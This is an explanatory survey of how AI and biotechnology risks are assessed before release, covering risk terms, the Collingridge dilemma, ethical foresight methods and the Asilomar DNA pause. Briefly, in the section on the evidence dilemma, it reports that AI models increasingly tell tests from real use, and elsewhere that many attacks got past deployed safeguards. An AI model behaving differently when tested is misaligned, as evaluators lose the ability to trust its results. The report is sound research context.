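# Assessing the risks of powerful technologies before they are deployed: AI and biotechnology

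## What it means to assess a technology before deployment, and why it is hard

Assessing a technology before deployment means trying to work out what harm it could do once it is used outside the laboratory or company that made it. Drug makers do this by running clinical trials, aircraft makers by calculating how often parts will fail, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) by testing what their models can do. The makers, and sometimes a regulator, then decide whether to release the technology, to whom, and with what safeguards.

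AI and biotechnology (the use of living things and their processes to make products) are both hard to assess before deployment, because many people can copy what they produce and use it for purposes the makers never had in mind. In AI, the difficulty comes mostly from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task, while older systems each did one. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI.

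### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A virus in a locked freezer is a hazard; the risk depends on the lock, who holds the key, and how far an infection would spread. Safety engineers use "risk" in this sense. General management standards define it more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, including good effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower meaning for AI, because the aim there is to protect people.

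Risk assessments need to report probability and severity separately. A one-in-ten yearly chance of one death and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, yet few regulators would treat them alike.

Often nobody can supply the probability of an outcome. This is called uncertainty when people know which outcomes are possible, and ignorance when they do not.

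| Term | Example from AI | Example from biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can find and exploit flaws in software | A stock of a dangerous virus |
| Risk | The yearly chance that criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, with the number of patients harmed | The yearly chance that the virus escapes through an infected laboratory worker, with the number of deaths |
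| Uncertainty | How likely a chatbot is to make the difference for a novice trying to build a biological weapon | How often a gene inserted into a crop will pass to wild relatives |
| Ignorance | An ability that appears during training and that nobody thought to test for | An effect of a released microbe on a species nobody thought to study |

More testing reduces uncertainty but does much less to reduce ignorance, because somebody has to think of an outcome before they can test for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, gives a version of this warning for red-teaming, in which a group plays the attacker and searches a system for weaknesses. Red-teaming often misses bugs, so finding none does not mean that the risk is low.

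### The five stages of risk management

Industries with long experience of dangerous products manage the risks through a repeating cycle, which the International Organization for Standardization describes in ISO 31000. Ziosi and colleagues adapt this cycle to frontier AI, dividing it into five stages, and find that each stage fits badly in places.

Planning means deciding what the product is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. A vaccine has a dose, a target disease and a group of patients. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and other companies adapt it for their own purposes, which blurs the line between maker and user. Acceptable risk is also harder to state for AI. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying fifty million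 hours a year would have such a failure about once in twenty years. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they must add safeguards or stop. Such a threshold marks the point at which a model could help with an attack, but it does not account for how many people would attempt one or how much damage they would do.

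**Identification** means listing what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process, then trace what would follow. This works for a chemical plant because the plant has a design to deviate from, but a model that people use for almost anything has no such reference point. Databases of past AI incidents help a little, but they rely largely on voluntary reports and are skewed towards events that drew publicity rather than the most probable or severe ones. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies focus more on what a model can do than on the tools it can access and the setting in which people use it.

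**Analysis** estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a similar analysis for AI, in which criminals use a model to harvest email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small firms. Each step becomes cheaper, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. Estimating the likelihood of the whole sequence requires a probability for each step, but many AI harms have no history from which to estimate one. Developers rely instead on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results, and the tests understate a model's capabilities when testers give it less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have.

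**Evaluation** compares the estimated risk with the limit set during planning. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses again. In aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the limit. AI companies mostly set their own, and they respond differently when a model crosses one. Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what already exists, but choosing the baseline is difficult. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each release can seem to add little risk even as the total risk rises. No one has settled how to combine a small chance of mass death with a near-certainty of some discrimination into one judgment of the whole model.

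**Mitigation** lowers the risk. Safety standards rank inherently safe design first, protective devices second and instructions last, because devices fail and people ignore instructions. In AI, the closest equivalent to safe design is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Safeguards added afterwards are easier to get around. In one public competition, participants made over 60,000 successful attacks on models that companies had already deployed.

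Developers cannot list the hazards of uses they have not imagined, and any hazard they miss at the start of this cycle is also missing from their risk estimate. They may therefore judge the total risk acceptable even though their estimate leaves out large risks.

### The Collingridge dilemma

General-purpose AI makes these difficulties acute, but the underlying problem is older. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), working mainly from nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. A technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but by the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

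Collingridge stated the knowledge half of his dilemma in a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), is that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". If that were strictly true, early assessment would be pointless. The weaker form, which appears in Genus and Stirling, is that people cannot know enough at the start to justify controlling the technology's development. Leaded petrol fits the weaker form better, because someone did foresee the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that around the time the United States settled on it in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that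 the damage would build up gradually. His warning was not enough to stop the product, and phase-outs came only decades later.

Genus and Stirling gather from Collingridge's books several reasons why technologies become hard to control. The broadest is entrenchment, in which other things adapt to a technology until changing it means changing them too, as suburbs and jobs adapted to the car. Competition also narrows the choice of designs, because rival firms or nations that expect the same future compete to improve one design and stop exploring others. Experts who owe their standing or funding to a technology grow dogmatic and shield it from criticism. In the case of lead, the findings of Kehoe, the dominant authority in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

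Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using electricity as his example. Planners forecast high growth in demand because a shortage seems worse to them than building too much. They build the power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast, so saving energy never looks like the safer choice. The final difficulty is scale. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and special infrastructure may make a technology cheap to run, but they raise what he called the control cost, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and he recommended preferring choices that are cheap to reverse.

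Several of these causes are already present in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. They also report that governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset. Investment and national plans can therefore entrench the technology before a given model reaches its first user, earlier than the usual accounts of the dilemma imply.

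Critics have challenged the sharp division between early and late stages of a technology's development. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies the argument's assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and questions all three now that science and technology have become intertwined. Genus and Stirling describe other critics, who object that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. Designers and users shape a product together as it develops, and much of the useful steering happens in that middle period.

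### Where knowledge and control do not conflict

Both halves of the dilemma cannot always hold, or nobody could ever have regulated a new technology well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the argument with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension is real but stronger in some cases than in others.

One group of successes involves new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists understand what that waste will do. Regulators can act on that knowledge early, but they often lag. For example, millions of polluting cars reached the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions. Acting late is good enough only where the damage is gradual and nature recovers.

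Nuclear power and civil aviation have succeeded even though their worst accidents are hard to predict. These accidents are rare and have complex causes, so neither calculation nor experience reveals much in advance. Engineers compensated by building in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the plants and aircraft. The article attributes about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths to Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. This comparison counters the claim that such risks are unmanageable, but it is less reassuring about technologies that anyone can copy, because the success depended on having few operators to monitor.

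The article adds a third group of manageable risks, those that arise from research itself rather than from products that later spread. Its hard cases include newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI closely fits the last two descriptions. Biotechnology includes both manageable and hard cases. A modified bacterium that makes a known chemical inside a steel tank poses mostly familiar risks, but releasing the same bacterium into soil may pose less familiar ones.

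### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the present-day form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may lock in ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave society exposed to AI's risks if they wait for conclusive data.

Bengio and colleagues' argument clearly resembles Collingridge's, but they count premature control as a danger in its own right. In his account, early control was the easy part, and the obstacle was knowing whether to use it. They give the example of rules that apply to a model according to how much computing power went into training it. Developers then learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models are run, which such rules may fail to catch.

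The other change is that waiting yields less knowledge than it used to. Collingridge could assume that experience with a technology would eventually reveal its effects, but evidence about an AI model may be out of date when it arrives, because people have moved on to a more capable one. During 2025, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, while major laws typically take years to pass. Testing before release does not make up for this lost knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on such tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

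Developers have already had to make release decisions under uncertainty. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards after tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### What AI and biotechnology share, and where they differ

That episode also shows how much the two fields now overlap. Some AI models predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and general chatbots can give expert-level laboratory instructions. Assessing an AI model may therefore require a biologist, and a biosecurity plan has to account for what chatbots can explain.

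AI and biotechnology are both dual-use, meaning the same work can be used for good or harm. Knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and an AI model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. An assessor therefore has to judge both the technology and the people who might obtain it.

AI systems and biological agents are both easy to copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and a laboratory can grow a large culture from a small sample. The original can still be expensive to make, and a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Who can make the original is therefore a poor guide to who will eventually have a copy. Harm can then spread faster than people can repair it, because nobody can recall an open-weight model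 or an infection that has begun to spread.

The differences matter just as much for assessment. A microbe that survives outside the laboratory can multiply, spread and mutate without any further human decision, whereas a copied AI model usually does nothing until someone supplies a computer and runs it. Assessment therefore centres on containment for living things and on access for most software.

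Software changes within weeks. A developer can correct a fault in a model that it runs on its own machines, or withdraw the model, which no one can do with a released organism. But test results for a model can also go out of date quickly, because an update or a new tool may give it abilities that the testers never saw. A biologist who measures how a bacterial strain grows can usually expect the finding to hold next year. Even with perfect instructions, someone working in biology also needs reagents, equipment and skill. It remains difficult to assess how much these requirements hold back a would-be attacker with AI help.

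People assessing either technology before deployment therefore rely on several kinds of evidence, each incomplete. Ethical reasoning can begin while an invention is still an idea, and the historical record shows how earlier warnings fared. Numerical models and expert forecasts give numerical estimates of future harms. Laboratory tests measure what an AI model or an organism does under controlled conditions, and field trials measure what it does in a limited real-world setting. The remaining effects are observed only after release, when mistakes may be much harder to correct.

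## Ethical foresight: reasoning about harms before there is data

Ethical foresight is the use of structured methods to reason about how people might use a new technology, and whom that use might wrong, before anyone can measure its effects. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, trace these methods to the forecasting techniques that governments and companies have used since the 1950s to plan policy and investment. Forecasters mainly wanted to predict what would happen, but ethicists also want to judge whether it would be wrong. That depends on how people end up using an invention, which inventors often fail to predict. For example, people once expected the telephone to be used mainly for broadcasting music.

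Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, describes two ways to identify ethical problems with a technology that is still being developed. In what he calls the generic approach, ethicists consider only the features that almost every version of the technology will share. For example, any nuclear power plant would produce radioactive waste, so people could debate the waste before a plant was built. In the forecasting approach, ethicists also imagine particular products and uses, such as nanoparticles that carry a drug to one part of the body. The generic approach involves little guesswork but finds few problems. Forecasting can find many more, though some will involve products that are never made.

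### Six families of method

Floridi and Strait searched the literature in 2018 for the most commonly cited methods and sorted them into six families. All of them involve at least some forecasting.

| Family | Inputs | Procedure | Product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panels and prediction markets | Judgements of experts, or bets by traders | A facilitator polls experts anonymously, summarises their answers and polls them again; in a market, people bet on an outcome | One forecast, or a short list of likely problems | Participants may misunderstand the technology, and companies fear leaks |
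| Technology assessment | Views of experts, citizens and affected groups | Interviews, surveys, focus groups and models, sometimes throughout development | Advice to decision-makers, or changes to the design | Slow, costly and hard to keep secret |
| Ethical technology assessment | Mainly the developers' own knowledge | Repeated interviews around a checklist of nine issues | A list of concerns and disagreements for the designers | Easy to miss what worries outsiders |
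| Techno-ethical scenarios | Past moral debates, current rules, promises about the technology | Build up the likely arguments, then judge how people will settle them | A story in which technology and morals change together | Describes what people will dispute, which may differ from what matters |
| ETICA, a European project on information technology | Government, academic and company texts | Collect the ethical issues in the texts, then rank them | Ranked issues and advice for policymakers | Inherits the errors of the texts, and the advice stays general |
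| Anticipatory technology ethics | Engineers' knowledge, forecasts, expert panels | Compare the technology, its products and their uses with a list of values | Issues at each level, with a judgement of their importance | Takes a long time and depends on the forecasts and the list |

The families differ most in whose knowledge they use. Experts on a Delphi panel never learn who gave which answer, and Brey (2017) explains in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* that this keeps forceful or high-ranking members from swaying the rest. Researchers have used such panels to list the ethical issues that new biotechnologies raise. Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using a prediction market to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology. One likely obstacle is that somebody must be able to settle each bet, which is harder when the bet is on whether a product will prove unfair than when it is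 on a launch date.

Technology assessment began as a task for experts advising governments. Later versions also include citizens and other affected groups, who in constructive technology assessment help shape the product from the start. Floridi and Strait think this works better for building ethical principles into a product than for discovering problems it might cause. It also exposes a company's plans to outsiders, so firms have reason to avoid it.

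Ethical technology assessment, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2006, avoids that exposure by relying mostly on the developers. They meet with the ethicist repeatedly, from early research until well after launch, so nobody has to predict far ahead. But relying on developers narrows the range of views, and they can overlook or undervalue a concern that would be obvious to the people the technology affects.

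ETICA has a different weakness because its researchers drew their issues largely from existing texts. They assumed that the whole discussion of future technologies gives as good a picture of the future as anyone can get. Brey doubts this because many of the texts did not use a forecasting method. The approach also does little about ignorance, since a search of existing texts cannot find a problem that nobody has written about.

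None of these methods settles which moral theory to apply. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties and rights, may read the same forecast and recommend opposite actions. Floridi and Strait advise using several theories at once, which reveals disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

### Brey's three levels

Brey designed anticipatory technology ethics to fix problems he saw in the earlier methods. Palm and Hansson's checklist, for instance, left out autonomy, human dignity and informed consent.

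Brey first distinguishes three levels that people often confuse. A technology is a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. An artefact is a product or procedure that engineers develop from those techniques, such as a reactor, a bomb or a smoke detector. An application is a particular use of an artefact, by particular people in a particular setting. An objection at one level need not apply at another, and objections to the bomb do not apply to the smoke detector. The most general problems are also not always the most serious. Brey thinks any fundamental objection to nuclear technology probably matters less than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

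The analysis starts with a forecast, which draws on different sources at each level. Engineers can describe the techniques and where they are heading. For artefacts and applications, ethicists read existing forecasts and then consult a wider group, including historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Company plans and even science fiction can suggest possible products, if someone then checks that they are feasible. Ethicists may also have to extend the forecasts, because a general forecaster may not examine how people could abuse a brain implant or which patients would go without a new test.

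At the identification stage, the ethicist compares these forecasts with a list of values, each restated as a condition that can hold or fail in the real world. Information privacy, for example, becomes people's ability to control who sees their personal information, and the ethicist checks whether the forecast device is likely to preserve that ability. Brey's checklist has four groups: harms, rights, justice, and well-being with the common good. He accepts that any such list is incomplete, so he also recommends searching the ethical literature and drawing on the moral intuitions of the people affected.

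At the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. The results can then go to designers or policymakers, or help divide responsibility among makers, sellers, users and governments.

Heritable gene editing is a good test case, though Brey does not work through it. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting person's descendants can inherit.

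At the technology level, the ethicist considers what is true of any heritable edit. The change, including any mistake, can pass to people who do not yet exist. If informed consent requires the chance to accept or refuse a procedure after learning its risks, no one born with the edit can have given it. Many people also object that altering genes violates the natural order. Brey gives this as a typical technology-level issue for genetic engineering, but his checklist does not include the natural order, so an ethicist who worked only from the list could miss one of the most familiar objections to the technology.

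At the artefact level, suppose a clinic offers to edit embryos to correct a gene that causes a fatal childhood disease. The editing tool might cut the DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells. These hazards come with the procedure, regardless of who uses it or why. Doctors would also have to follow the children for decades to learn whether the edit had harmed them, which raises a privacy problem for people who never chose to take part.

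The application level shows differences between uses that cannot be seen from the procedure alone. One couple may have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs, another could have one by testing several embryos and choosing an unaffected one, and a third may want a taller child. Brey also tells the ethicist to consider people who do not use the procedure. Families who cannot afford it might become more disadvantaged, and people living with the disease might receive less support as fewer children are born with it. His checklist covers these points under the distribution of risks, equal treatment regardless of disability, and justice between generations.

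In the evaluation stage, ethicists weigh the issues against each other. Parents already make irreversible choices for their children, which weakens the objection about lack of consent, although few of those choices affect great-grandchildren. For the couple who could test embryos instead, editing offers little extra benefit, so even a modest risk counts heavily against it. The couple with no alternative have much more to gain. The case of the taller child assumes that editing can change height reliably, which may never be possible because height depends on thousands of genetic variants. An ethicist might therefore reach a different conclusion in each of the three cases, but would still need laboratory work to learn how often the tool would cut in the wrong place.

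### Scenarios in which moral views change

This analysis judges a future practice by the values that people hold today. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, argue that this overlooks how technology can change those values. Most assessment tools deal with hard impacts, the measurable effects on health, safety and the environment. Technology also has soft impacts on social roles, moral norms and people's sense of who they are. Privacy might come to matter less where personal information is everywhere, and the meaning of responsibility might change as people rely on software for decisions. An ethicist who treats morality as fixed would then judge the technology by standards that its eventual users no longer share.

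Floridi and Strait, following Boenink and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of moral change that happen at different speeds: slow shifts in abstract principles, changes in institutional rules such as those on informed consent, and frequent local adjustments. They use self-driving cars to illustrate how one kind can lead to another. The cars might first alter how planners lay out cities and how people feel about driving a petrol car. Insurance policies and accident law might change next, and eventually so might the general idea of who is to blame for a death on the road. In their view, foresight is more reliable for local changes because these involve fewer unknowns.

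Building a techno-ethical scenario takes three steps. The ethicist first sketches the moral landscape, meaning the new technology and the beliefs, practices and regulations related to it, often including how these came about.

Next, the ethicist works out the likely controversies, using a catalogue of arguments that have recurred in past disputes over technology. Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip compiled this catalogue under the name NEST-ethics (for "new and emerging science and technology"). The ethicist lists what promoters promise, then the objections that critics are likely to raise. Some objections will be practical, for instance that the technology will not work. Others will concern rights, harms, fairness or the good life. The ethicist then adds replies to each objection and further objections to those replies, until the list forecasts a whole debate.

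Finally, the ethicist uses past trends and similar cases to judge which resolution of the debate is most plausible. The ethicist then adds that resolution to the scenario, because it changes the rules under which the technology develops next.

Boenink and colleagues illustrate their approach with a scenario set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, in which advances in molecular medicine change how society regulates medical experiments on people. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, by the same three researchers (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink), applies the approach to screening for inherited susceptibility to common diseases.

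Brey's main criticism is that predicting a moral debate does not show what is morally important. The public may never notice a serious problem hidden in a complicated system, and it may argue fiercely over a supposed danger based on a misunderstanding. Floridi and Strait add that people who rely on a catalogue of past disputes may miss a new kind of problem, especially one affecting groups that earlier writers ignored.

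Changing values also make future harms harder to judge. Suppose a scenario shows people in 2050 living contentedly under constant surveillance. Their contentment might mean that today's worries were misplaced, or losing the wish for privacy might be part of the harm. The scenario can raise this question, but answering it requires a moral argument about whose standards should count.

### Preparing without predicting

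Some scholars have responded to the weakness of forecasts by aiming instead to improve society's ability to notice a technology's effects and respond to them, even if nobody can know them early enough. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines anticipatory governance as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage new technologies while this is still possible. That last condition recalls the Collingridge dilemma.

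Guston divides this capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means exploring several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. Engagement means involving the public, for example by asking residents whether they accept a field release of modified insects near their homes. Integration means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside the scientists, so that a concern can change an experiment while it is still being planned. Guston grants that these efforts may not be complete solutions, but argues that they can push technology towards more humane ends.

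Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, in *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, define the closely related idea of responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation". They developed their framework partly alongside a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four dimensions. Anticipation, which they distinguish from prediction, means thinking through what might happen. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and motives, and inclusion means that people outside the laboratory have a say. Responsiveness means that the project can change course as a result. The framework depends heavily on responsiveness, because anticipating, reflecting and consulting do not affect a project if the team cannot change its plans.

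Ethical foresight is less vulnerable to bad forecasts when it aims for preparedness rather than accurate prediction. A laboratory may still learn to watch for side effects by considering a scenario that never comes true. But this aim also makes failure harder to recognise, since wrong predictions no longer count against the approach. Supporters would have to show some other benefit, such as faster detection of harm or better decisions.

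### Nordmann's objection and the replies

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that much ethical foresight is spent on the wrong problems. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a pattern of argument in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. People introduce a bare possibility with "if", and after "then" they treat it as something on its way that demands a response. For example, they might argue that if machines could one day read thoughts, then lawyers must start protecting mental privacy. Nordmann's most extreme example concerns ageing. If medicine could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might resemble murder, but some advocates go on to claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

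Extrapolation can hide the same slide. Nordmann cites the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, it would be close to the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate, but nothing guaranteed that it would. Nordmann adds that steering a spelling device is far from transmitting a thought.

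He gives three reasons why this matters. First, foresight that depends on credulity does not deserve to be taken seriously. Second, ethical concern is scarce, so attention given to implausible futures is taken away from developments already under way. Third, people will change along with their technology, so judgements made today about a distant future are either paternalistic or empty. Boenink and colleagues also accept that morals will change, but conclude that ethicists should try to imagine how.

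Nordmann wants ethicists to examine what already exists, such as the promises scientists make to win funding, or to wait until a real problem appears, as happened with the toxicity of nanoparticles. He contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming, in which people first made sure the trend was real. In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that preparedness does not require knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant because similar accidents have already happened. He blames a fixation on the latest science for the failure to foresee fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers.

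That paper also replies to two critics, one of whom, Rebecca Roache, had pointed out that philosophers speculate whenever they use thought experiments. Nordmann replies that a thought experiment is only ever presented as a "what if", whereas speculative ethicists tell people to get ready. The reply is fair, but it narrows his objection considerably, because the objection would not apply to a techno-ethical scenario as long as its readers remembered that the story was invented.

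Guston complained that an "ethical ostrich", who ignores the future to concentrate on the present, may help to prolong present injustices. Nordmann answered that people can imagine a better or worse society and judge whether they want it without treating it as a forecast. This approach works well for choosing goals but is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide which hazards to test for next year.

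Other defenders say that Nordmann has mistaken exploration for prediction. Brey considers foresight more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. When several firms are already building household robots that store personal data, foreseeing a privacy problem takes little speculation. But in 2017 he thought that probably nobody could reliably know whether there would be robots with superhuman intelligence and consciousness within thirty years.

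Nordmann's preference for waiting is hardest to defend when the first real case could be a catastrophe. Biologists who worry about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, cannot wait for one to escape before assessing the risk. For hazards like this, speculation constrained by known biology may be the only assessment available in time.

Some of Nordmann's judgments about what was incredible have also held up poorly. He criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. AI models have since taken on a great deal of work that only people could do in 2007, and governments and companies now plan for more capable systems. If ethicists had followed Nordmann's advice, they would have started thinking about such systems much later. Still, he was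 right that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to prepare for it, since the same could be said of countless things that never happen.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes a compromise, summarised by Brey, that treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. Society cannot yet tell whether the technology is acceptable, so it postpones that question and decides whether the experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel sets thirteen conditions for this, including that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the hazards, that the experimenters contain those hazards as far as they reasonably can, and that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. Brey suggests using foresight where it works and experiments where it does not. Even the experiments require some foresight, because nobody can contain a hazard without some idea of what it is.

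### Whether the methods find real problems

To test a foresight method directly, researchers could give two teams the same new technology and let only one use the method. Both teams would list the problems they expected, and years later the researchers would compare the lists with what had happened. Even this test would be flawed, because a correct warning would look like a false alarm if it led designers to prevent the problem.

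Tests of this kind seem to be rare. Brey wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet thoroughly tested current foresight methods, and that traditional forecasting had had only limited success. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, found 40 methods for anticipating the ethical or social harms of new technology, 37 of which use qualitative data. They compare the methods by features such as cost, intended users and safeguards against bias. This comparison helps a design team choose a method it can afford, but it does not show which method would give the most accurate warnings.

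The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, included a comparison group when it piloted a tool for policymakers with 12 people at a conference in Dubai (*Ethical foresight in action*, 2024). Half of them discussed a short factual scenario. The other half received the same information as a detailed timeline, with quotations from people affected by the events. After 90 minutes, the organisers judged that the second group had explored more viewpoints and proposed policies better suited to different circumstances. Participants in that group said the quotations made the effects easier to imagine.

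This is encouraging but weak evidence. The groups were tiny, and the people who judged the discussions had also organised the trial and led the groups. The longer scenario might have produced a richer discussion because it contained more to discuss. It also took participants a long time to absorb, which is awkward in a tool for busy officials, and one participant felt that it left little more to say. Most importantly, the pilot measured the quality of the discussions, which does not show whether the groups could identify the problems that would actually arise.

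*Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* proposes something closer to a test of accuracy for techno-ethical scenarios. It sets out three projects, on medicines, replacement body parts and prevention. Each would pair a historical case with careful speculation about disputes that related technologies might provoke in the near future. The historical cases can show whether the framework fits past debates, but researchers who know how a debate ended may find the fit too easily. The speculation is a better test, provided that somebody later checks it against what happened.

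Katie Shilton's findings on engineers' use of Brey's method, as reported by Floridi and Strait, suggest that ethical foresight often comes too late or is never properly considered. Teams usually needed a finished prototype before they could begin, and by then they had already built some values into the design. Teams working on infrastructure, which ordinary users never see, struggled to picture its social effects and could more easily argue that governments or the public should solve an ethical problem.

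Foresight methods are also hard to apply inside companies. Most give little guidance on who in a firm should carry them out, and a firm hurrying to launch a product has a strong incentive to skip slow interviews with outsiders. The methods tend to consider a product separately from the company that makes it. When Facebook, which helped fund Floridi and Strait's research, launched a dating service, the launch raised questions about combining data across its products that a small dating company would not face. Floridi and Strait suggest that firms could save time by having AI agents imitate malicious users on a test version of a product. Such a simulation can reveal abuses that its designers know how to specify, but social effects involve far more variables and much less data. Floridi and Strait conclude that no foresight process can fully overcome the commercial pressure to move quickly.

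Researchers already have material for better tests of ethical foresight. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to describe the broader impact of their papers, which produced a large set of predictions, with known dates, by researchers about their own work. Boenink and colleagues' Dutch scenario ends in 2030, so researchers will soon be able to compare it with how medical experiments and the rules for them changed.

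## What past warnings and false alarms show

It can take decades to find out whether a prediction about a new technology was right. For older technologies that time has passed, so researchers can look up who warned of harm, when anyone acted and what happened next. They usually do this through case studies, which can explain in detail why a warning did or didn't change a decision. Case studies are much weaker evidence of how often warnings are right, because researchers usually choose cases knowing how they ended.

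### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and the laboratory did not go ahead. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces a first conference on the hazards, held in 1973, to Mertz's plan.

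In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but laboratories appear to have kept to it.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. According to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the few lawyers present warned that if the scientists did not take the lead on safety, less sympathetic outsiders would.

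Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: scientists should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

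| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, especially primates, into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
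| High | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to useful antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too serious to attempt yet | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None judged adequate |

Berg and colleagues conceded that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". For example, primate DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, though nobody had measured how often that happened.

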